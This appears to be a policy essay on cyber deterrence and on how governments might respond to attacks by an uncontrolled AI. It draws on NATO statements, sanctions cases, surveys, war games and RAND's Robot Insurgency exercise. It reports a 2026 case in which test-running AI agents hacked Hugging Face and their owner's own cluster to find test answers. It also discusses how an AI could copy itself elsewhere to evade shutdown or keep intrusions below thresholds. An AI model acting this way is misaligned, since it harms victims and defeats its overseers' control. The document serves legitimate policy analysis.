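In 2026, NATO has kept its threshold for invoking Article 5 over a cyberattack vague. Its senior cyber official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, told a conference in Warsaw in May that a cyberattack could in theory trigger the article on its own if its scale and impact were severe enough. Defence24's *NATO allies rethink cyber posture amid growing attacks* reports that the allies were still discussing how to impose consequences on attackers.

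Two months later, on 13 July, NATO issued its *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), which calls Russia's persistent cyber activities a threat to the allies' security. The allies declared themselves ready to use "the full range of capabilities" and to respond when and how they chose, within international law. The full text, in HSToday's *NATO's North Atlantic Council Condems Russia's Malicious Cyber Activities*, does not mention Article 5. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reported that on the same day the EU imposed sanctions and accused a branch of Russia's security service of sabotaging heating and power plants in Poland. An attacker could infer that sabotage on this scale had not reached the threshold for collective defence. Vague thresholds tend to become clearer as attackers see which attacks draw no military response.

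In early December, NATO officials repeated that a serious cyberattack could lead the alliance to invoke Article 5, according to *В НАТО оценили рост уязвимости альянса перед кибератаками* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet RT of a report by the news site Rapporteur. Ellermann-Kingombe said that years could once pass between attackers finding a weakness and using it, but AI could reduce this to hours or even minutes. NATO's Council decides by consensus among 32 governments, so an attack could easily be over before they agreed on how to classify it. Malek and Nelwan, two Dutch cybersecurity officials, had already argued in *Bridging the Gap* (2025) for clearer authorities and rehearsed crisis plans, partly because of the ambiguities around Article 5.

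### What the statements assume about the attacker

These declarations can deter only attackers who learn of the threat, have something to lose and expect the defender to identify them. Governments and criminal gangs usually meet the first two conditions, and they meet the third often enough for the threat to matter.

An uncontrolled AI might meet the first condition better than most criminals do. The public text used to train language models probably includes many of these documents, and an AI with an internet connection can look up the rest. It is less clear whether the AI would think the threats applied to it. In 2011 the White House had in mind terrorists, cybercriminals, and states and their proxies. The 2026 strategy is about adversaries, criminals, hackers and spies. It mentions AI only as a tool for defending networks, a technology to protect and a foreign product to compete with.

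As for having something to lose, a hacker can go to prison and a state can lose trade or territory. An AI could lose its computers and any money it controls, though it might not care about losing them. The third condition usually means finding a person or government to hold responsible. In July 2026 the EU was able to name a Russian agency. If nobody directs the AI, there is no such agency, although people may still be helping it or own the machines it runs on.

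No government drafted these statements to address an AI that nobody controls, but some are worded broadly enough to cover one. The Pentagon's 2018 definition of a strategic attack depends on the damage, regardless of who caused it, though it is hard to see what a nuclear response would target. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which a terrorist group carried out rather than a state. France's position is narrower. Its armed forces ministry generally accepts a right of self-defence only when an attack can be traced to a state, so an AI acting for nobody would probably fall outside it. The EU's sanctions apply to people and organisations, so they could reach somebody who gave the AI money or technical help, but a travel ban on the AI itself would achieve nothing. The American promise of 2026 to "disable cyber threats" fits best, because a government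 can keep it without knowing whether the attacker can be persuaded to stop.

Precise thresholds could be especially risky with an AI that plans well, because it could carry out thousands of intrusions and keep each one just below the threshold. NATO's and France's provisions on cumulative attacks are a sensible answer, but they work only if somebody notices that thousands of small incidents in different countries have the same source.

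Deterrence requires advance warning, but the warning can ruin an attempt to disable an AI. If a government announces that it will cut the power to any data centre hosting an uncontrolled AI, the AI has a reason to copy itself elsewhere before the outage.

Still, a declaration could influence people, even if it can't influence the AI. The owner of a data centre might check customers more carefully after learning that the authorities could shut the building down. Somebody thinking of renting servers on an AI's behalf might decide that the money was not worth a prison sentence. A neighbouring government would be less likely to mistake a raid on a server hall for the start of something worse.

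### The proposed AI deterrence strategy

The most detailed recent proposal for a declaratory policy on AI is the national AI deterrence strategy in *AI Security Priorities*. It is meant to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI systems, or coercing the people who work on them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. The strategy came first for importance, although it was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Because it is designed to protect AI from foreign governments, it does not meet the needs of people facing an uncontrolled AI, who need something closer to protection from the AI itself.

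The proposal responds to a gap in American policy. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and the US government has not made clear what it would do if another state stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A foreign government might reasonably conclude that the risk was acceptable. If the United States then retaliated, it would face the consequences of escalation without having given a warning that might have prevented the theft. Gekker and colleagues mention sanctions and diplomatic consequences as possible responses, but leave the matching of attack types to levels of response for further research.

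They recommend combining clarity and vagueness. Officials would write a detailed, largely secret policy for their own use and derive from it a short public statement that was deliberately less specific. The secret policy would help officials respond consistently and in proportion, while the public statement would not tell attackers exactly where the threshold was. This is better than a vague statement with no decided policy behind it. But Lewis's objection still applies, because outsiders can't see the secret policy and so can't easily tell a government with a careful plan from one that is bluffing.

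Writing the policy would involve the State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments as well as the intelligence agencies, and no office is currently responsible for coordinating them. The policy would also have to cover cases in which the accused state denies involvement. According to Gekker and colleagues, the American government can usually trace major cyber operations but finds it harder to produce proof it can make public.

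Gekker and colleagues consider AI systems as attackers elsewhere in their agenda. One priority is to study how an AI agent might attack the infrastructure it runs on, and others concern permissions and controls for such agents. They treat all of these as engineering and risk management problems and include no declared response if the controls fail.

Their two-part design could be adapted to that case. The secret part would specify who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and in which buildings. The public part could state what the authorities would expect of data-centre owners and who would pay for the lost business, without revealing to the AI where anyone was looking.

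## What governments have done and what experiments show

Governments have usually responded to cyberattacks much more mildly than their declarations allow. They name the attacker, expel diplomats, impose sanctions or bring criminal charges. Governments are known to have bombed hackers only in conflicts where they were already bombing the hackers' side. *Cyber legalism* (Kello, 2021) describes a "punishment problem" in the West, in which other countries keep attacking its interests while its leaders keep warning how serious the attacks are.

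### Sanctions and expulsions

In November 2014, hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, published the company's emails and threatened cinemas that planned to show its comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month. On 2 January 2015, the Obama administration imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten people, though officials admitted that the ten had not necessarily taken part in the hack. North Korea had been under heavy sanctions for years, so there was little left to sanction. Its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and the next year they released WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

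Seven weeks after the 2016 presidential election, the United States responded to Russia's interference by expelling 35 Russians it described as intelligence operatives, closing two Russian country estates and imposing sanctions on two Russian intelligence agencies. Russia did not retaliate until the following summer, when Congress was passing further sanctions. It then ordered the American missions in Russia to cut 755 staff. By then, Russian military hackers had released NotPetya, malware that was aimed at Ukraine but did billions of dollars of damage to companies in many countries.

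There is some evidence that Russia behaved differently in the 2020 presidential election. American intelligence agencies reported in 2021 that Russia had again tried to influence voters, but that they had not seen the persistent attempts to get into election systems that they saw in 2016. The sanctions may have contributed, but so may better-protected systems or the American cyber operation that reportedly cut a Russian propaganda company off from the internet during the 2018 congressional elections.

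In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, and used it to spy on nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The Biden administration responded in April 2021, four months after the break-in came to light. It expelled ten diplomats, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds directly from the state. Russia expelled ten Americans. By October, Microsoft was reporting that the same hackers were targeting companies that resell its services, and in January 2024 it found them in its own executives' email. This was espionage, which the United States also practises, so Russia had little reason to think it was expected to stop spying altogether.

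Albania went further than any of these. In July 2022, Iranian hackers took down many of its government's online services, apparently because Albania sheltered an Iranian opposition group. On 7 September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iran's diplomats 24 hours to leave. The United States added sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry two days later. Another attack hit the Albanian police's border computers that week. Rama later said that Albania had considered invoking NATO's Article 5 but decided against it.

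The largest case of 2026 is the theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on about 29 October. The FBI took two days to blame North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI also published the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and asked companies to block any transaction connected with them. The thieves were already moving the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions to hide where it came from (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). By 12 November, the authorities had frozen more than $2.7 billion (Sinkewicz, 2026, *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*).

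That is over 40 per cent of the money, though less than half, and a much more tangible result than the Sony sanctions achieved. Freezing stolen funds works whether or not the thief cares about being punished, so it would be worth trying against an AI that pays for its computers with cryptocurrency. Radcliffe adds that North Korea relies on such thefts partly to get round existing sanctions, so years of economic punishment may have given it another reason to steal.

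None of these attackers gave up hacking. This is only weak evidence that the responses failed, because nobody knows what the attackers would have done without them. The punishments were small compared with the good intelligence or billions of dollars a state could gain, so in the deterrence condition *C* was low even when *q* was fairly high. No government has tried severe economic punishment for a cyberattack alone, so we have hardly any evidence about its effects.

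### Air strikes on hackers

On 24 August 2015, an American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a 21-year-old from Birmingham and the Islamic State's best-known hacker, near Raqqa in Syria. Two weeks earlier, he had published the names and contact details of more than 1,300 American soldiers and officials and encouraged sympathisers to attack them. Ardit Ferizi, the Kosovan who had stolen the list, was arrested by police in Malaysia, where he was living, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States could not send police to arrest Hussain in Syria, but it was carrying out air strikes there.

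On 5 May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed hackers working for Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled the territory. The two sides had been exchanging rockets and air strikes all weekend. Israel's military said it had already stopped the hackers' latest attack by digital means, so the bombing must have been meant to prevent future ones. A spokesman announced that Hamas no longer had any cyber capability. Less than a year later, the military reported that Hamas had been trying to infect soldiers' phones by posing as young women online.

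People often cite these strikes, correctly, as proof that a cyberattack can lead to a kinetic response, meaning one that uses physical force. But they are weak evidence about whether a cyberattack would make a government start using force. In both cases, the two sides had already used this level of force against each other many times, and the opponent had few means left to escalate.

The strikes were attempts to disable a hacking group by killing people with rare skills, which can work for a while. Another hacker, Siful Haque Sujan, reportedly took over much of Hussain's work and died in an air strike that December. The Islamic State never became a dangerous cyber power. If an AI were disabled, a copy could take over much faster than a newly trained hacker could.

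A physical attack can also lead to a digital response. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone after attacking several oil tankers. President Trump approved air strikes but cancelled them at the last minute because he worried that deaths would lead to further escalation. He still allowed an operation to disrupt Iranian computers, which let him respond without killing anyone. Iran's supreme leader then blocked any large, direct retaliation, according to War on the Rocks. Any calm ended by September, when the United States blamed Iran for an attack that briefly halved Saudi Arabia's oil production.

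In 2019, the cyber operation was the mild choice. Governments facing an AI that is better than they are at hacking would lose this option, because a cyber operation would probably be ineffective.

### What the public would support

The historical cases can't show how people would react to a cyberattack that killed thousands, because there hasn't been one. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider therefore asked almost 1,100 Americans to read about a fictional attack on a power plant and say how the country should respond. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes the nine versions of the story. The attackers used a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the result was economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Because the effects were the same for each kind of attack, any difference in the answers between kinds of attack had to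 come from the means.

Kreps and Schneider reported on Good Authority, a political science website, that when the attack killed thousands, 42 per cent of respondents supported air strikes in return if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. If the respondents were evenly divided, only about 120 people read each version, so the 13-point gap between the cyber and conventional versions is not much larger than chance could produce. But the difference between cyber and physical attacks was statistically significant across the whole experiment.

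Israeli and German researchers got a different result with a more vivid experiment. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed professionally made television news reports to people in the United States, Britain and Israel. In two versions, terrorists derailed a train and killed seven passengers, by hacking in one and by conventional means in the other. In two others, they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. A control group saw no report. The 1,848 participants then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes on military and civilian targets from 1 to 6.

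Support for retaliation was as high after the cyberattack as after the conventional attack when the cyberattack killed people, but about 0.4 points lower when it only cost money. Shandler and colleagues conclude that people treat a cyberattack like any other attack once it kills, which they call a "lethality threshold".

The two experiments produced different results on whether the gap persists when people die. One possible reason is that Kreps and Schneider asked specifically about air strikes, whereas Shandler's scale also included cyber strikes, so someone who wanted to retaliate only by hacking would have raised the score. Respondents may also react differently to terrorists than to an unspecified enemy, and to a video than to a paragraph. Nationality doesn't explain the discrepancy, because Kreps and Schneider surveyed only Americans, and the Americans in Shandler's experiment wanted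 about the same amount of retaliation whichever report they saw. The differences in Shandler's results came mainly from Israel and Britain.

In Shandler's experiment, the control group supported retaliation as strongly as people who had watched a deadly attack. The researchers suspected this was because people who hear only the word "attack" imagine a bad one, and a follow-up experiment with 737 people supported this explanation. These results suggest that a vague early report of an AI attack could produce more demand for force than an accurate report of what the AI had done.

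Anger explained a substantial part of the effect, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not. Participants became angry even though the news reports described the hackers as unidentified. Shandler and colleagues cite earlier research in which angry people supported punishing third parties who merely resembled the culprit. If an uncontrolled AI killed people, the public would have no obvious human enemy to be angry with, and might well blame the country whose company had built the AI, even if that country was trying to help.

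Other surveys suggest that people want a proportionate response and don't insist that it go beyond cyberspace. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023), Americans judged attacks that differed in several features at once, and they supported retaliation in kind. They demanded the harshest responses when an attack caused deaths. Billions of dollars of damage had about the same effect as several deaths, according to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, and it mattered less whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military. In an American poll about the SolarWinds hack, half of the women wanted sanctions, 27 per cent a cyberattack and 13 per cent a physical response, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*. Only 48 per cent of all respondents had seen much news about the hack, so many presumably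 formed their opinion as they answered.

All of these surveys were about retaliating against someone. Switching off a data centre in one's own country is a much smaller step than bombing another country, and the public might support it more readily. But it might also interrupt people's own internet service, which respondents to a survey about air strikes don't expect to lose.

### What players do in war games

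War games put people under more pressure than surveys do and make them argue with colleagues before deciding. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders as players. The opponents attacked with large cyber operations, in one case with effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. The organisers told the American teams who was responsible, but no team responded to the cyberattacks. One player explained, "This is cyber, it's different psychologically."

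Players were reluctant to start a cyber conflict too. In five of the six games, they launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch cyberattacks. Some worried that hacking could lead to nuclear war. The sixth game went differently because the American team's leader decided to escalate early to dominate, starting with cyberattacks and following with a large conventional offensive.

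Six games are too few for statistics, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer designed one that they could repeat. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), 580 players in 115 teams each acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, a neighbouring country had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In the second, it had invaded. Some teams had a secret way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, some learned that the neighbour could hack theirs, some were in both situations, and a control group was in neither.

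In the first scenario, teams relied mostly on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. Forty per cent included cyberattacks on military targets, and none used nuclear weapons. After the invasion, 85 per cent ordered air attacks, but only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. Fear of being hacked mostly made teams more careful, though the researchers had wondered whether it would make them strike first. Only teams that could hack the enemy used nuclear weapons. Among these, 21 per cent of those with no weakness of their own did so, compared with 11 per cent of those with one.

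To make sure they could still retaliate, some of the vulnerable teams also gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons or handed the decision to automated systems. If the opponent were an AI that was good at breaking into computers, automating the response would give it another system to break into.

*A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022), an earlier paper on the same series of games, reports that cyber operations had little influence on the overall violence. Teams used them to support diplomacy before a war and military operations once it had started. The crisis in these games began with an uprising and an invasion, so the games are good evidence about how people use cyber weapons in a conventional conflict but only indirect evidence about how they would respond to a cyberattack by itself.

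Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, two other American scholars, reached similar conclusions from games and survey experiments. People facing a military crisis with many kinds of response available tended to use cyber operations to calm it. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, describes a 2019 brief that presents such operations as "escalatory offramps", ways for great powers to influence a rival without sending troops. In a related experiment, reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), 52 per cent of 800 people recruited online chose to de-escalate. Another 30 per cent moved to a different domain by choosing a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent chose an offensive cyber operation.

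An article published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agrees that cyber operations have not led to escalation in day-to-day competition. But it argues that there is no empirical evidence that this holds in military crises, when people have little time and are primed to expect the worst from an ambiguous intrusion. The 2019 drone case provides some evidence from a crisis, though only a single example.

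*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes the newest game, Tantalus, which was designed to observe deterrence. Deterrence is hard to observe because when no attack happens, an outsider can't tell whether anybody had planned one. In Tantalus, players first choose an action, then receive threats from the others, and may then change their minds, so the researchers could see what each player had intended to do. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional attack. But players made such threats much less often when they expected a cyberattack, as though they thought being hacked was inevitable.

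This is the best experimental evidence that cross-domain threats can deter human hackers. If it holds outside the game, governments have been too resigned. It is much weaker evidence about an uncontrolled AI, because the players who changed their minds were people with a position to protect. RAND has run an exercise on an uncontrolled AI, but the opponents in all the games described here were imaginary states or other players.

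### Why governments hold back

The simplest explanation for this restraint is that cyberattacks have done too little damage to justify a war. Their effects are often reversible, and they have killed hardly anyone. Demands for retaliation in the surveys rise with the number of deaths, which supports this explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, since players at the Naval War College did nothing even after damage on a nuclear scale.

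Shandler and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jardine and Porter in which doubt about who the attacker was severely reduced public support for retaliation. But knowing who attacked doesn't seem to be enough to make governments use force. The players at the Naval War College knew who had attacked them. The FBI named North Korea two days after the Binance theft, and the authorities responded by freezing money.

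Perhaps people feel that digital acts are different from physical ones. The player's remark about psychology suggests this, and so do Kreps and Schneider's results. Their possible explanations are that Americans can't yet imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 11 September, that the deaths might come days after the attack, and that there are no bombs or bullets to fear. *Responding to Uncertainty*, another study of support for retaliation, points out that people's psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism are similar, so it isn't clear why they would want to respond less forcefully to a cyberattack. In Shandler's experiment with a deadly train crash, the difference disappeared. The feeling is probably real but may not last beyond the first cyberattack that kills many people.

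A fourth explanation, that governments fear what the opponent would do next, fits the historical record at least as well. Governments used force against the Islamic State and Hamas, which they were already fighting, but not against Russia and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on relations between the states concerned. In their view, hacking has worked as a "pressure-release valve" in the fairly stable period since 1991 by giving leaders a nonlethal option, but it could help start a war in a tenser period.

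Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, likewise argue from the evidence as a whole that conflict has steadily intensified within cyberspace and has not yet escalated out of it, but that the major powers have mostly avoided fighting each other with any weapon during those years. They write that states sometimes "just want to hurt", and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine showed that some of the restraint depended on circumstances.

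These explanations imply different responses to an uncontrolled AI. If governments hold back because damage has been low, they will act once the AI does serious harm. If they hold back because they fear retaliation by a nuclear-armed state, they may be quicker to use physical means against an AI that has no state behind it, at least inside their own borders. But if officials feel that a digital attack calls for a digital answer, they could rely on hacking back for too long. This last possibility is hard to dismiss because the people who did nothing in the war games were experienced officials.

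### How AI could change the pattern

AI could end this restraint even if states remain in control of their hackers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, examined how improvements in AI would affect 18 arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict. One claim is that conflict escalates within cyberspace but not yet out of it. Lohn agrees that responses have mostly been restrained and digital, apart from some arrests and sanctions. More damaging attacks could change this, and so could a greater number of attacks, which Lohn thinks is the likelier effect of AI.

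Numbers matter partly because damage adds up and partly because of accidents. Suppose that each attack has a chance *s* of doing enough harm to provoke a response outside cyberspace, whatever the attacker intended. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks does so is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *s* is one in 10,000, to take an invented figure, a hundred attacks carry a risk of about 1 per cent and ten thousand carry a risk of about 63 per cent, although no single attack is more dangerous. AI could also raise *s* if attackers let it make decisions because it is fast or cheap rather than reliable. People find it difficult to judge what another country will regard as an escalation, and Lohn expects this to be harder for an AI, especially one trained mainly on material from the attacker's own culture. Better models may make fewer mistakes. An attacker might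 even consult the same AI system that advises its victim, find out what response it would recommend, and stop just short of provoking that response.

AI might equally help keep conflicts digital. If it makes hacking easier, it also makes hacking back easier, and a government that can respond quickly by digital means has less reason to use physical, legal or economic ones. This could well happen between states, but it is unlikely with an uncontrolled AI that is better at hacking than the government.

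Fear of retaliation also helps restrain attackers today. Lohn observes that even criminals protected by a foreign government probably recognise that its patience has limits and choose their targets accordingly. WannaCry, NotPetya and attacks on hospitals show that this restraint is far from complete. An uncontrolled AI might not feel such fear at all. Unlike human hackers, it also would not be discouraged by repeated failures, though each failure could still reveal its methods and the machines it was using.

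According to Lohn, the public might become numb to constant attacks or stop tolerating them. Governments might let companies disrupt attackers' networks. Defenders might also withdraw from the digital domain by disconnecting services they can no longer protect, though for some services this would be as catastrophic as an attack.

A conflict with an AI would move faster than governments are used to. Healey and Singh borrow the idea of "feedback lag" from engineering, which is that the longer a system takes to respond to a signal, the harder it is to tell what effect the signal has had. Governments took more than five weeks to respond to the Sony hack, nearly eight to respond to the attack on Albania, and four months to respond to SolarWinds. These delays did little harm, because sanctions work about as well a few months later. But if an AI had copied itself elsewhere in the meantime, cutting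 the power four months late could easily miss it.

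## Finding out what is attacking and whether a threat can move it

Attribution, establishing who or what carried out an attack and who is responsible for it, is one reason that answering a cyberattack takes time. When an AI agent does the hacking, these can be separate problems. Investigators may soon see from the speed and pattern of the commands that software is working on its own, but not whose software it is or whether anybody is directing it. Even identifying the model may not answer those questions, because an intelligence service, a criminal gang and a software company can all run the same one.

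### Four kinds of attacker

An attack by AI agents could come from a state, criminals, a company whose AI is acting outside its instructions, or an uncontrolled AI. These attacks might all leave much the same traces on the victim's computers, but they call for different responses.

| Attacker | Who could call off the attack | Sensible first response | Costly mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state using AI | Its government | A warning, then sanctions or something stronger | Punishing the wrong state |
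| Criminals using AI | The criminals, or a government that shelters them | Freezing money, making arrests, pressing that government | Treating a crime as an act of war |
| A company's AI acting outside its instructions | The company | Telling the company | Retaliating against a firm that would have helped |
| An uncontrolled AI | Possibly nobody | Finding and isolating the machines it runs on | Threatening a government whose help is needed |

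Threats make most sense against a state or a gang, because the people behind the attack can decide to stop it. A company whose AI has broken into someone else's computers will usually want to stop it too, so phoning the company is quicker than threatening it, and compensation can be discussed later. If nobody controls the AI, there may be no one to contact.

The right category can change during an attack. A company's or gang's AI becomes uncontrolled if it copies itself to machines that its operator can't reach. A government that ordered an attack might also claim that its AI had escaped. The claim would be hard to disprove, and other countries might offer the government help when they should be imposing sanctions on it.

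### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which people had to choose a response before they knew what they were facing. RAND ran the exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former American officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group spent two hours playing the committee of senior officials that advises the president in a national security crisis.

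The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The organisers did not tell the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

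During the first turn, the players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The first and last of these responses conflict, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation.

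The responses therefore conflict most over how to treat China. A government that could rule China out, but could not tell terrorists from an uncontrolled AI, could ask for Chinese help in either case. Even partial attribution is therefore useful, and investigators might show fairly quickly that a particular state was not involved, long before they knew who was.

The players also said they would favour more aggressive action if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. In a real crisis, leaders with that uncertainty would probably not know the attacker's identity either, so they would feel the most pressure to strike when they had the least evidence of who was responsible.

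Some measures suited any attacker, and Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. The players chose to strengthen the digital defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The name "no-regret" is slightly generous, because isolating a data centre also cuts off its other customers. The players asked for estimates of the economic and social harm that their emergency measures would do, but nobody had any.

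They also had no quick way to analyse an AI model, trace its owner, or tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and many pointed out that the people with the necessary skills mostly work for private companies. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or how to shut those down without shutting down everything. They wanted backup systems, communications that the AI had not compromised, a channel to Beijing prepared in advance, and ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis. In the second turn, they wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. They also felt they needed to understand something of its motives before trying to communicate with it. In two runs they discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy machines needed for the recovery.

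The exercise recorded experts' judgements about how to respond but did not test whether those responses would have worked, and the organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs. It is good evidence that experienced officials would disagree about what to do and feel unprepared, but not that cooperation with China or an isolated data centre would stop such an AI. The organisers also identified the attacker for the players after a week. A real attack in 2026 took about as long to attribute, but only because the AI had an owner who investigated.

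### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into its servers, took login details and copied some internal data. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. The model might have been a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

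Hugging Face still assumed that people were behind the attack. On 20 July, Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying it believed it had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability, and they had searched for the answers to the test.

For five days, the public knew that an AI had carried out a serious attack but did not know whose AI it was. The visible trail led to several parties that had nothing to do with the attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the agents launched it from an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, who had left the application open to the internet. The agents also used public text-sharing websites and one account on each of four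 other services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data.

A forceful response during those five days would have hit some of these. Taking down the Modal customer's application might have been reasonable, since the agents were using it. Attacking Modal itself, or raiding its offices, would have punished all its other customers and a company whose own systems the agents had not broken into. None of these actions would have reached the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they were breaking into one of the company's own research clusters from 13 to 19 July. OpenAI stopped them by ending the tests, and later deactivated and encrypted the main model involved.

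A government looking for a foreign culprit could have made a worse mistake by blaming China. Some strong open-weight models are Chinese, though anyone can download them. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after commercial American models refused to examine the malicious code. If investigators had found signs of such a model in the attack itself, somebody would probably have suspected China.

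There is no sign that anyone considered a forceful response. The known damage was small, and the victim went to the police. The case shows where force would have landed, but not how strongly a government would be tempted to use it. If the agents had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, a government would have found it much harder to wait five days.

The way the attribution came about is also discouraging, because it depended on the agents' owner, and an uncontrolled AI has no owner who can check the logs and admit responsibility. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, which it could analyze with AI in hours rather than the usual days. The records showed how the agents had moved through its systems but not whose they were. That answer came from OpenAI, whose staff found the agents' activity after a security alert on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face on 20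 July.

Even an owner can miss what its AI is doing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that in September an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face as early as 13 May. OpenAI said its August report had covered the event, but researchers thought the probing went further than the report described. In another case, which involved the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI employees reportedly learned that their AI was responsible only after an outside group found the activity.

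Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that they had not, because they did what they were asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Who could switch the agents off matters more for choosing a response. OpenAI could and did, so it still had control of the agents even though they had acted outside its instructions. But that control did little good until somebody noticed it was needed.

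### When a threat outweighs the gain

Attribution affects deterrence as well as the choice of response. In the condition for deterrence, *qC* + *k* > *pG*, the term *q* is the chance that the defender carries out its threat. The defender has to identify the attacker before it can do this. So *q* is really the product of two chances: *a*, that the defender attributes the attack correctly, and *r*, that it then goes through with the threat. The cost of an attempt, *k*, is close to zero for software and can be left out. If *g* stands for the gain that the attacker expects (the old *pG*), a threat deters when

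*arC* > *g*.

The table applies this to an attacker that expects to gain 10. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | *a* | *r* | *C* | *arC* | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution is a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.4 | 40 | 8 | No |
| Attribution is reliable | 0.9 | 0.4 | 40 | 14.4 | Yes |
| Reliable, but the attacker has little to lose | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.72 | No |
| Certain punishment, but still little to lose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |

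With *r* at 0.4 and *C* at 40, the threat begins to work when *a* passes 0.625. Better investigators can therefore deter an attacker even if the punishment and the government's resolve stay the same. But they can't help if the punishment would hurt the attacker less than the attack would benefit it, because the chance of punishment can't exceed 1.

Punishing the wrong party weakens deterrence too. Suppose there is a chance *m* that the defender blames this attacker for somebody else's attack even if it behaves itself. It then expects to lose *mrC* by staying out of trouble and *arC* by attacking, so only the difference can deter it:

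(*a* − *m*)*rC* > *g*.

With *a* at 0.9 and *m* at 0.3, the left side falls from 14.4 to 9.6, and a threat that used to work now fails. A government that punishes quickly on weak evidence gives every suspect less reason to refrain from attacking, even though it may look tough.

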